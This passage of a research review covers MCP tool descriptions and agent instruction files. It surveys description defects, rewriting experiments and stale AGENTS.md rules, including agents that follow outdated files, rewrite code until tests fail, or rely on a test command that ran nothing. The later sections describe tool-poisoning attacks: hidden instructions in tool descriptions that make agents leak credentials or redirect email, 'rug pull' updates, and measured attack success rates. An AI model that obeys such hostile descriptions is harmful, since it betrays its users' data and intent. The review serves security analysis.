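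Hasan and colleagues collected 856 tools from 103 servers. They identified six components of a good description from Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, such as tutorials, blog posts and Reddit threads. Three models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B) then scored every description from 1 to 5 on each component. An average below 3 counted as a "smell", a programmers' word for a sign of poor design. For example, the `airbnb_search` tool scored 3, 2 and 3 for purpose, an average of about 2.7, so its purpose was classed as unclear.

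| Component | Tools with a defect | Agreement between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: what the tool does | 56.0% | 0.82 |
| Guidelines: when and how to use it | 89.3% | 0.85 |
| Limitations | 89.8% | 0.84 |
| Explanation of parameters | 84.3% | 0.90 |
| Length and completeness | 79.1% | 0.76 |
| Balance of examples and explanation | 77.9% | 0.62 |

97.1% of the tools had at least one defect. The 23 servers run by official organisations, including PayPal and GitHub, did not score significantly better than the 80 run by the community.

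The last column is an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the three scoring models agree perfectly. It is the only check on the scores, since no person scored a sample for comparison. The researchers argue that models should be the judges because models are the ones that read the descriptions. But scoring a description against a rubric is a different task from using it to call a tool, so the three models can agree on a score that has little to do with how well the description works.

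The rubric is also strict. A description of one or two sentences scores 2 for length, however simple the tool. Parameters explained only in the schema score 1, although the model receives the schema together with the description. The short `get_stock_price` definition at the start of this report would fail on both counts, though a model seems unlikely to get anything wrong with it. A description can get full marks for examples without including any if its prose is sufficient, so most of the 78% that failed on examples were presumably just short.

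### Comparing descriptions with code

The second survey, *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. The researchers gathered 10,831 servers from public directories in March 2025 and extracted the tools from their source code. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare descriptions with code, list the problems it found and sort them into categories. They then arranged these into 18 types of defect under four headings: accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness.

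The most common accuracy problem was misstating what a parameter means, with 3,449 cases. Under functionality, 3,572 descriptions were confusing about what the tool does and 2,972 did not indicate when to use it. The return value was missing from 3,093 descriptions, and 2,904 contained irrelevant detail. The paper gives no accuracy figure for GPT-4o-mini's labels.

It also reports that 73% of servers have repeated tool names, which is a different kind of problem. A name like `read_file` is clear on its own, and the repetition causes trouble only when an application loads two servers that both use it.

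*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower definition. It counted a tool as defective if its description did not match what the code does, was too vague to establish what the tool does, or left out a side effect, such as a weather tool saving the user's city to a profile. The researchers also used a model as the judge, but prompted it once to confirm a match, once to look for a mismatch, and again to settle any disagreement between the two answers. Of 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers, 9.93% were inconsistent, most often because the description overstated what the code does.

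The 97.1% and 9.93% figures differ largely because they are based on different definitions. From both figures, it seems that most published descriptions lack detail and a minority are misleading.

The results also depend on which servers were sampled. Hasan and colleagues took their servers from four earlier research projects, which favours servers that work. Wang and colleagues read source code without running it, so their sample may include many servers that no model will ever use. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying passwords. Only 48.8% worked. On those servers, 2,759 of 2,766 tools had a description and no schema had a serious fault, so completely undocumented tools are rare.

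None of these surveys weighted tools by how often models call them, so they show only what share of published descriptions lack something the surveys' authors consider important. Measuring how many tasks fail as a result would require running the same tasks with different descriptions.

### A better description among five equivalent servers

Wang and colleagues tested which tool the model picked, but not whether it completed the task. For ten kinds of server, they wrote descriptions that did well or badly on one of their four qualities and gave GPT-4o-mini 100 requests per server. They used random identifiers so that the tools' names could not influence the choice.

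Descriptions that clearly stated the tool's function and when to use it received 17.8% of selections, and those that did not received 6.2%. The gap was 8.8 points for accuracy, 5.9 for completeness and 1.5 for conciseness. The eight rates, two for each quality, add up to 89%, so all the versions probably competed for each request. A clear statement of function mattered most for brief requests such as "Read file", while completeness mattered more for detailed ones.

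The model never saw the code, so it could not have known which descriptions were accurate. The accurate descriptions were probably also more specific about parameters and behaviour, which may explain the result for accuracy. If so, a specific but false description might have done just as well.

In a second test, the researchers formed ten groups of five real servers that do the same job, such as managing files or calendars. They rewrote the description of one server in each group to meet their standard and left the other four alone. The rewritten server received 72% of selections on average, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Its share ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems.

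That baseline is an assumption, because the researchers don't report how often the model picked the same server before the rewrite. They also don't report whether they varied the order of the list, which strongly affects some models' choices. They kept the rewritten descriptions about as long as the originals, so length alone is unlikely to explain the result. But persuasive edits that add no information also attract calls, so winning 72% of selections doesn't prove that a description is more useful. The advantage also depends on the competing descriptions. If all five developers rewrote theirs equally well, their average share would still be 20%.

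### Rewriting descriptions and running the tasks

Hasan and colleagues measured task success directly on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks with 202 tools in six areas such as finance and web search. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the descriptions to add the missing components. To get accurate examples and limitations, they ran the tools, including on requests that should fail, and gave the model the logs. The rewritten descriptions therefore had new facts as well as better wording.

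Four models then attempted the tasks. A step is roughly one round of the model deciding what to do next.

| Model | Tasks solved, original text | Tasks solved, new text | Average steps, original text | Average steps, new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.24 | 8.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.78 | 14.06 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.33 | 14.79 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.46 | 6.97 |

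The paper's headline figures are median changes across the four models, with success rising by 5.85 percentage points and the number of steps by 67.46%. Success rose in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and area and fell in four (16.67%). On finance tasks, it rose in all four models, by 15 to 32.5 percentage points. GLM-4.5 could not run the tasks on code repositories with the new text, so its overall scores with the old and new text may not cover the same tasks.

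Only the last row compares two runs by the same team. For the other three models, Hasan and colleagues took the original scores from the paper that introduced MCP-Universe, because repeating the whole benchmark was too expensive. They also had to use a different web search server, and this or any other difference between the two set-ups would show up as an effect of the new descriptions.

Qwen3-Next-80B completed 13 more of the 231 tasks, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.02). It received a shorter rewrite, with only the purpose, guidelines and limitations, because the full text was too long for it. Its average number of steps fell by about a quarter, although the paper reports that 74% of its tasks took more steps, so a minority must have taken far fewer. The 67% increase in steps therefore comes entirely from the three models with borrowed baselines. The increase may well be real,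 since longer descriptions could encourage models to explore more, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the gain in success.

### Which parts of a description help

To run these tests, Hasan and colleagues extended the benchmark's MCP client with the router mentioned earlier. The router stores each component of the original and rewritten descriptions separately in a database. A setting determines which components the model receives and in what order. A company that uses someone else's server could use a similar router to try several descriptions on its own tasks.

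The researchers used the router to remove components for five combinations of model and area. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the original descriptions' scores for comparison.

| Components in the description | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Location, GPT-4.1 | Repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 40.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
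| All five rewritten components | 57.5 | 31.0 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 18.2 |
| All except examples | 55.0 | 26.7 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 12.7 |
| Purpose and guidelines | 67.5 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 12.7 |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5 | 24.5 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 16.4 |
| Purpose and examples | 62.5 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 26.3 | 10.9 |
| Purpose and parameters | 40.0 | 20.0 | 6.1 | 15.8 | 18.2 |

No combination was best everywhere, but a shorter text often did about as well as the full one. Across the five columns, the full text solved 57 of 192 tasks, and the best shorter versions from each column solved 61 in total. This comparison slightly favors the shorter versions because the researchers picked the best one in each column after seeing the scores. 3D design has only 19 tasks, so a single task changes its score by about five percentage points.

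Removing the examples made no statistically significant difference, which fits Anthropic's advice to give examples low priority. However, the versions without examples solved 52 tasks in total, five fewer than the full text, and a test this small can't rule out a modest benefit from examples.

The finance column shows how a longer description can be worse. The guidelines for the stock-price tool included a useful, hard-to-guess instruction to set the end date one day later than the model might expect, because the tool returns the previous day's closing price. But the limitations section, which GPT-4.1-mini also wrote, mentioned an unresolved contradiction about prices within a day. Hasan and colleagues suggest that such remarks confused the model and diluted the useful advice.

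A defect's prevalence is a poor guide to how much it hurts performance. Poorly explained parameters were among the most common defects in the survey, at 84%. Yet in the same column, GPT-4.1 scored 40% on finance tasks when descriptions contained only a purpose and explained parameters, the same as with the original text.

### Stricter and newer tests of rewriting

In *AT-AT*, Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 read records of past runs in simulated customer service and revise the tools, which GPT-4.1 then used. They ran each test task 30 times before and after the change because an agent's results vary from run to run.

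When Claude could edit only the descriptions, the success rate hardly changed. It went from 52.2% to 51.3% on the airline tasks, from 77.0% to 74.1% on the shop tasks, and from 29.5% to 31.2% on the telecoms tasks, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The cost per run roughly doubled on the airline and shop tasks and nearly tripled on the telecoms tasks. An earlier rewriting method, DRAFT, significantly lowered the success rate on the telecoms tasks, to 25.6%.

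When Claude could also edit the tools' code, telecoms success rose to 36.8%, a significant gain. One type of edit made a tool return the customer's remaining data, so the model no longer had to subtract usage from the limit. This version also received more of the past records in its prompt, so the code edits may not explain the whole difference.

GPT-4.1 gained 11 points from new descriptions in Hasan and colleagues' test but showed no clear gain in this one, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement. The original descriptions on MCP-Universe may have had more room for improvement, or the borrowed baseline may have made the gain look larger than it was.

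Description edits did better on three MCP servers that Netflix uses internally. Claude edited the descriptions using logs of real use, and a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then handled new requests. Total tool calls fell from 411 to 295, and costs fell on all three servers. The number of completed tasks rose from six to eight out of 11 on one server and did not change on the other two. With only 26 test tasks, the evidence on success is weak, but the drop in tool calls shows that new descriptions don't always add steps. Edits that address mistakes found in logs may work differently from edits that fill in every heading of a rubric.

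In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite descriptions of tools it had never seen in use. One example is a tool that looks up the year a scientific work appeared. When asked about Newton's law of gravitation, a model entered "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title. Once the description specified that the tool needs the full title, the model entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*.

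With GPT-4.1, the rewritten descriptions raised success on requests that needed several tools from 33.5% to 44.6%. The test supplied the correct result after each step, so early mistakes did not affect later steps. Prompting a strong model to follow general documentation guidelines achieved 41.5%, most of the gain, and did slightly better than the rewritten descriptions on single-step requests. EasyTool, the older method that condenses descriptions, did worse than the original text. On a different benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 1.4 points. Stronger models may benefit less from rewriting, but the benchmarks differ too much to be sure.

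### Learning what a poorly documented tool does

A model can also learn what a tool does by trying it. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this, *OpaqueToolsBench*, with three kinds of task: calling ordinary functions, playing chess with the help of chess programs, and searching a collection of documents. They removed or withheld the documentation and tested GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

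Their method, ToolObserver, has a model attempt a task with the existing tool descriptions. A second model uses the record of the attempt, including any error messages, to revise the descriptions, and the cycle repeats. For the function tasks, the method handles each request separately, without access to the right answer. For chess and search, it revises the descriptions using training tasks and their outcomes.

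In the function tasks, both models scored zero when they had real descriptions but no information about the parameters, because they kept calling the functions without any arguments. ToolObserver raised the score to 86%, compared with 95% with full documentation. When the models had only meaningless function names, ToolObserver reached 80% with GPT-5, while an earlier method that tests each tool in isolation reached 44%. Afsar's sample shows that real tools rarely lack this much information, so these scores don't measure the harm from the defects the surveys found.

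Learning from use worked less well when a tool's behaviour was hard to infer from single results. In one search test, ToolObserver raised GPT-5's accuracy from 18.1% to 21.9%, close to the 22.5% it achieved with full documentation. When the model also had a tool that searched the whole collection, ToolObserver raised accuracy only from 21.8% to 22.1%, compared with 27.8% with full documentation.

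In one chess test, the tools were copies of the same program set to different strengths, so the strongest was always the right choice. GPT-5 picked it every time with full documentation, on 24.9% of moves with no documentation, and on 29.1% with the learned descriptions. Those descriptions recommended the weakest copy for spotting immediate tactical gains and the strongest for complex strategic play. The second model had assigned each copy a plausible speciality instead of identifying one as the best for every move.

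## Instruction files in code repositories

A context file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md describes a repository whose code and documentation the agent can already read, so an agent can follow the file closely and still solve no more tasks than it would without the file. By contrast, when a tool has no other documentation, its description can give a model facts that it could otherwise learn only by trial and error.

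Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories and labelled the contents of 332 by hand. Of these, 75.9% covered testing, 70.8% covered how to write the code and 68.1% covered the project's architecture, but only 14.8% covered security and 14.5% performance. The median length was between about 335 and 535 words, depending on which coding agent the file was for.

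### More steps, about the same success

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with and without context files. The researchers used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues from popular Python projects, where an agent solves a task only if its changes pass a set of tests. Those projects had no context files, so each agent wrote its own with the command its maker recommends. The researchers also built a benchmark, CTXBENCH, with 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written context files. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

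| Agent and model | SWE-bench, no file | SWE-bench, model's file | CTXBENCH, no file | CTXBENCH, model's file | CTXBENCH, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

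On average, model-written files lowered success by about half a percentage point on SWE-bench and two points on CTXBENCH, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21), but the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038). The paper gives this margin as 7%, a relative difference equal to about four percentage points. Each agent attempted each task only once, and a single CTXBENCH score has a standard error of about four points, so the test could have missed a modest gain from a good file.

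The effect on cost is clearer. Files written by models raised it by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on CTXBENCH, and files written by developers raised it by a little under 20%. Every agent took more steps when it had a file, and most models also seemed to take more steps when tool descriptions were richer.

The agents followed the files' instructions, so a failure to follow them can't explain why success rates hardly changed. Agents called `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Repositories whose files mention `uv` presumably use it, which would explain part of that gap. But adding a file also increased the use of such tools on the same tasks, and the agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files.

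A better explanation is that the files mostly repeated what the agents could find anyway. Many contain an overview of the repository, yet agents given a context file took about as many steps to reach the first file that had to change as agents without one. GPT-5.1 mini took more, partly because it searched for the context file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, when the text was already in its input. Gloaguen and colleagues then deleted the repositories' other documentation and reran three of the agents. In these runs, the model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files.

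They also tested GPT-5.2 with one section at a time removed from the model-written files. Without the section on testing, the average cost of a CTXBENCH task fell from $0.47 to $0.37, and success went from 68.1% to 66.7%, a difference of two tasks. On SWE-bench the cost also fell, and success rose by about three points. Neither change in success was significant. The testing instructions made the agent do extra work without measurably improving its success on these benchmarks.

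The instructions can still be useful to the people who wrote them. A rule about logging style or commit messages is meant to make code fit the project, and a benchmark that only runs tests doesn't measure whether the rule was followed. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to requirements like these that the repository doesn't already document.

### How large could the effect on correctness be?

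A non-significant difference doesn't show that two conditions are equivalent, because a small experiment misses most real differences. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) instead tried to establish how large the effect could be. The study ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three Python repositories, 15 for both agents and two more for Codex alone. The agents received no context file, the full AGENTS.md in their prompt, or a set of topic files they could open when needed. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times in each condition, for a total of 288 scored runs.

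Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs with no instruction file, 55.6% with the full file and 55.6% with the topic files. Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%, respectively.

An equivalence test starts from a margin δ, the largest difference that the researcher would treat as unimportant. It then tests two claims about the true difference d:

d ≤ −δ and d ≥ δ.

If the data contradict both, d must lie between −δ and δ. In practice, the researcher computes a confidence interval for d and checks whether it falls entirely inside the margin. For example, an interval from −4 to +8 points fits within a margin of 10 but not one of 5. Khatri averaged the three attempts at each task, resampled the tasks 10,000 times to get a 95% interval, and found that every difference between conditions stayed within 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex.

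These bounds partly reflect which tasks were in the sample. On most tasks, an agent either passed every time or failed every time, whatever it had been given to read. Each such task adds a difference of zero, which narrows the interval. On four tasks that Codex passed only some of the time, it passed 7 of 12 runs (58%) with no file and 5 of 12 (42%) with one. Khatri's simulations suggest that an experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and that detecting 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri therefore calls the bounds descriptive. They make a large effect on tasks like these unlikely, but a small effect in either direction is still possible.

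Khatri also read four failures in which the agent's code nearly passed. In one, from the compiler project opshin, the agent built the whole requested optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, it had learned the relevant rule from reading the code but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill, not knowledge of the repository.

The distinction is less clear in a task from Google's Firebase library, which needed the program to renew a login token before it expired. The agent instead wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice, but one sentence in a context file could have prevented it if the developers had foreseen the task. The file they had written did not help. When Khatri reran this task and one from opshin, Codex failed both every time in every condition. Claude Code passed the Firebase task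 in two of three attempts with no file, one with the file and none with the topic files, but these are too few runs to show that the text did harm.

One instruction did seem to save work. The opshin file warns that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and its average time fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066. Khatri noticed this pattern only after the main analysis, and it comes from four or five tasks. Still, following the warning plausibly helped, since an agent can't easily tell from the code how slow the tests are.

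### Studies that found benefits

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, gave Codex 124 small tasks from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 seconds to 70.3, and the median number of output tokens fell 16.6%. They didn't measure whether the code was correct, though they checked 50 results by hand to make sure the agent had made a real attempt.

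This looks like the opposite of the rise in cost that Gloaguen and colleagues found. The choice of agent is unlikely to be the only reason for the difference, since both teams ran Codex with a version of GPT-5.2. Some of it comes from what they measured. Output tokens and time don't capture the full cost, and the median total token count in Lulla and colleagues' runs rose by 1.3%. But in Gloaguen and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 also wrote about 20% more reasoning tokens with developers' files. Reasoning tokens count as output, so the different measures don't fully explain the disagreement.

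The two studies used different tasks and different files. Lulla and colleagues accepted only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files, whereas the average CTXBENCH change was 119 lines and the longest nearly 2,000. They also kept only repositories whose AGENTS.md covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project. Directions may save the most searching when the change is small and the project is well described. This is a guess, because nobody has yet tested both kinds of task with both kinds of file.

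Khatri offers another explanation, that the same task can be harder for one agent than for another. A file can only change the outcome of a borderline task, one that the agent might either pass or fail, and six of the 15 shared tasks were borderline for exactly one of the two agents. This could explain why studies of correctness disagree, but not Lulla and colleagues' result, which isn't about correctness.

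*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that an instruction file can raise an agent's success rate. In their method, a model invents ten bugs in a repository, tries to fix each in a single reply, judges the attempts, and edits the guidance to address their shortcomings. This cycle repeats three to five times, and the guidance is kept under 3,000 characters. On 500 SWE-bench tasks, each run four times, the small open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 25.5% with no guidance, 28.3% with an automatically generated summary, and 33.0% with the refined guidance. Both gains over no guidance were statistically significant.

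The refined text made the agent finish more often, but not more accurately. Success is the share of tasks with a usable patch (a code change that the benchmark can apply and test) multiplied by the share of those patches that are right:

- no guidance: 41.7% × 61.0% ≈ 25.4%
- refined guidance: 56.2% × 58.6% ≈ 32.9%

The whole gain is in the first factor, which may explain why the result differs from the others. The researchers limited the agent to about 16,000 tokens of context, and without guidance it produced no usable patch for more than half of the tasks. A stronger agent that nearly always produces a usable patch would gain little this way.

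Shepard and Albrecht argue that how the guidance is produced determines whether it helps. The refined text beat the plain summary, but the plain summary also beat no guidance, so the weaker agent probably explains part of the contrast with Gloaguen and colleagues. The guidance is also model-specific, since text tuned for Qwen disrupted the work of a different small model.

Adding more content does not reliably improve results either. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had models rebuild five small Python libraries from only an AGENTS.md file, and tried all 31 combinations of five kinds of content. Including all five kinds did not reliably help, even though the agent had no code to read. The most useful kind was a description of the functions for Gemma 4 and a list of rebuilding steps for GPT-5.4.

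### Outdated and contradictory rules

Developers add to context files more readily than they delete from them. In a sample of 100 later edits, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found new instructions in 66 and deletions in at most 19, so old rules tend to stay. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched the context files of 356 repositories for names of functions, scripts and other code that had since disappeared, and flagged at least one in 23.0% of the repositories. Their detector is crude. Of 50 flagged names that one of them checked, 32 were outdated, and the detector misses anything added to a file after its first version.

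Contradictions within a single file are harder to detect. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) used a model to look for them in the instruction files of 100 popular projects and confirmed 16 of the model's 28 findings by hand. One file told agents to put new components in `packages/ui/components` and, further down, to put them in `packages/components`. The researchers didn't run agents on these files, so their results don't show which instruction an agent would follow.

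Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, tested agents on three outdated lines from active repositories. They asked Claude Code to fix 22 bugs with each line left as it was, corrected, or removed, for a total of 732 runs. One line was a test command in the AGENTS.md file of pyflow, a program for analysing Python code. The tests had moved to another folder in July 2026, but two later edits to the file left the command unchanged.

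Agents ran the test command on the old test folder in 78 of 80 runs. That folder did not exist, so the command ran no tests. But the agents usually ran the command in a way that showed only part of its output, and this made it report success to the agent's software. As a result, the agent's first check of its own fix tested nothing in 19 of the 40 runs with Sonnet 5.5.

With the old command, the agents still fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, as many as with the corrected line, so a developer who looked only at finished fixes wouldn't notice the problem. Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls in a typical run with the old command and 5.8 with the correct one, although this difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the line was deleted, Sonnet also made 7.8 calls, partly to work out how to run the tests.

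The effect of an outdated line depends on whether the task leads the agent to it. When a procedure for adding components named an old folder, agents went to that folder in 55 of 80 runs, mostly when the bug report was vague about where to look. An old file location that no task required had no effect in 84 runs. No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the next session would start with the same wrong line. Agents mentioned the mismatch in their final reply in only 21 of the 133 runs where they used an outdated path.

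An agent working in a repository soon discovers that a path in the instruction file is wrong, but it can follow an outdated convention without any such sign of a problem. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file required `print` for messages where the code used logging. When Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol added a feature, 90.1% of their choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code.

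Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and mostly followed the file anyway. Codex went further in 20 of its 80 runs and rewrote existing code to match the file. In 17 of those 20, the project's original tests then failed.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code where documentation and code disagree and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%, the rewriting stopped, and the tests passed in all 160 runs. In all their projects, though, the repository's instruction file was outdated and the code was current. A team switching from `print` to logging might update the file before the code, and the added sentence would then direct the agent to keep using `print`. The agent can't tell from the mismatch alone which one is outdated, so the rate of compliance doesn't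 show whether it should follow a repository's file.

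## Security tests with descriptions written in bad faith

Developers who leave an old rule in an instruction file usually still want the agent to work well, but a tool description can come from someone who wants the agent to act against its user, for instance by handing over private files. Such a description enters the model's input the same way an honest one does.

The security company Invariant Labs named this attack tool poisoning in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) defines tool poisoning as malicious instructions, visible to models but not to users, in a tool description. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which instructions reach a model through third-party material rather than from the user. A hostile description can misstate what its tool does or needs, interfere with the use of other tools, or arrive in an update after a person has approved the tool.

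### False descriptions, interference and later changes

Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on Cursor, a coding agent, using a tool with a false description. The tool appeared only to add two numbers, but its description led the agent to read files containing credentials and send their contents along with the numbers. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the full input, even when expanded. The tool did add the numbers, so the result didn't reveal the theft either.

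Even a user who reads the whole description can't easily check it against code that runs on someone else's server. As *ETDI* (2025) points out, a tool's author can copy another provider's name or call a tool "official", and nothing in standard MCP verifies the claim. The provider misbinding study tested models on such copies. Many mismatches between description and code in real tools are presumably honest mistakes, so a mismatch doesn't prove bad faith.

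A description can also change how the model uses a different tool. In a second demonstration, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server with another tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description made the agent send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent didn't have to call the malicious tool, because the tool's description was in the input from the start. A user checking the record would have seen an ordinary call to the trusted email tool, with the wrong address only in its arguments. Google Cloud's advice to prefer a read-only query tool also reaches the model through a tool description, so a client can't treat every mention of another tool as an attack.

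When a tool's description changes after someone has approved it, their review no longer covers what the model reads. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull". Microsoft (2026) describes how it could happen in a finance team whose agent handles supplier invoices. The team adds an outside server that checks bank details, and the manager approves it without a separate security review. Later, an update changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary that users see. The new text leads the agent to collect unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to its next bank-details check. An analyst who asks a routine question about a supplier still gets a normal answer.

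No single step in this example looks wrong. The analyst has permission to read the invoices, and the company has approved the server that receives them. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reports that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes, so users may get no warning of the update.

### How often models followed hostile descriptions

*MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies 31 kinds of attack on MCP systems and reports success rates for 27 of them, based on ten runs per case. Attacks using descriptions that claimed an ability the tool lacked succeeded in 70% of runs. The rate was 80% both for descriptions that interfered with another tool and for descriptions that changed after approval.

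The researchers also tried three kinds of description against existing harmless tools. A run counted as a success if the agent used the malicious tool or produced the result the tool's author wanted. The table gives the number of successes in ten runs.

| What the malicious description did | Weather tool | Web page tool | Server search tool | Tool-calling tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed how the agent used the existing tool | 8 | 7 | – | – |
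| Claimed to replace the existing tool | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Claimed to be the best tool | 7 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

Ten runs are too few to rank these attacks. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the difference between seven and nine means little. The last row also needs a control, because a model picking at random between two equally suitable tools would choose the one with the boastful description in about half of the runs. Five successes would therefore be no evidence that the boast worked. Guo and colleagues don't name the model they tested, so the rates are hard to apply to other models.

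Someone who only wants their tool to be called more often can tune its description by trial and error. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can raise a tool's average share of selections among five similar tools from about 20% to as high as 81%.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of harmful instructions in *MCPTox*. They took 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers and wrote 1,348 cases, each adding one malicious tool definition to a server's ordinary list. An attack succeeded only if the model called a legitimate tool to do the harm. The researchers recorded the calls that models wrote, with no user to approve or stop them.

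Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average. The rate ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered an argument in a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. These may be the hardest for a model to recognise, because the call itself matches the request.

Models almost never refused, and even the highest refusal rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, was below 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried out the user's request and ignored the hostile text. In 18.9% of the failures, however, it called the malicious tool directly. Wang and colleagues count this as a failed attack because it is less stealthy, so the average success rate probably understates how often the descriptions had some effect.

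They also conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better. Their results for reasoning support this, since turning it on raised the attacks' success rate by between 22 and 35 percentage points in all four Qwen3 models. The evidence on size is mixed. With reasoning on, the rate was 41.8% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion.

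The rates also depend heavily on how the attacker writes the text. Qwen3-8B followed malicious instructions in at most 0.1% of cases when they were taken from a benchmark that hides them in tool results and placed in tool descriptions instead. The same model followed instructions written for MCPTox in 41.8% of cases with reasoning and 14.0% without. A model that resists one set of attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to others. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would respond.

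### The application around the model

The same model can also give different results in different applications. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven MCP clients in November 2025, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On each client they tried four hostile tool descriptions, meant to read private files, record the user's activity, create a deceptive link, and run a program from the internet. They rated 16 of the 28 results safe, seven partly safe and five unsafe.

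Cursor accounted for four of the five unsafe results. Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but Cursor ran several models under its default setting, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Claude Desktop and Claude Code are a better comparison because both used Sonnet 4.5. Claude Desktop refused to read the private files, while Claude Code was only partly protected.

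Some of the ratings are weak evidence of resistance to hostile text. Two clients passed the link test because they run in a terminal, where the researchers considered clickable links impossible. In the test with an outside program, Cursor and Cline, another coding agent, ran the program when explicitly instructed to, which is a different failure from obeying a description that the user hasn't seen. Several of the safe results came from the model's refusal rather than any check by the client, so they might not hold with a different model.

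### Demonstrations and harm in real use

All of these success rates come from researchers attacking their own test systems. Invariant Labs showed that the attacks could work in a widely used product, but it named no victims in its disclosure.

Microsoft reported in June 2026 that attackers' techniques of this kind were "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents". However, the invoice case in its disclosure is a worked example, and Microsoft withholds details of any affected organisation. It also gives no number of attempts, success rate or estimate of losses. The disclosure is evidence that attackers are using these techniques outside the laboratory, but it doesn't establish how much damage hostile descriptions have done.

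Huang and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. To estimate harm, we would also need to know how many people connected agents to the affected servers, whether the agents followed the poisoned text, and what the agents could access.

### Defences and their limits

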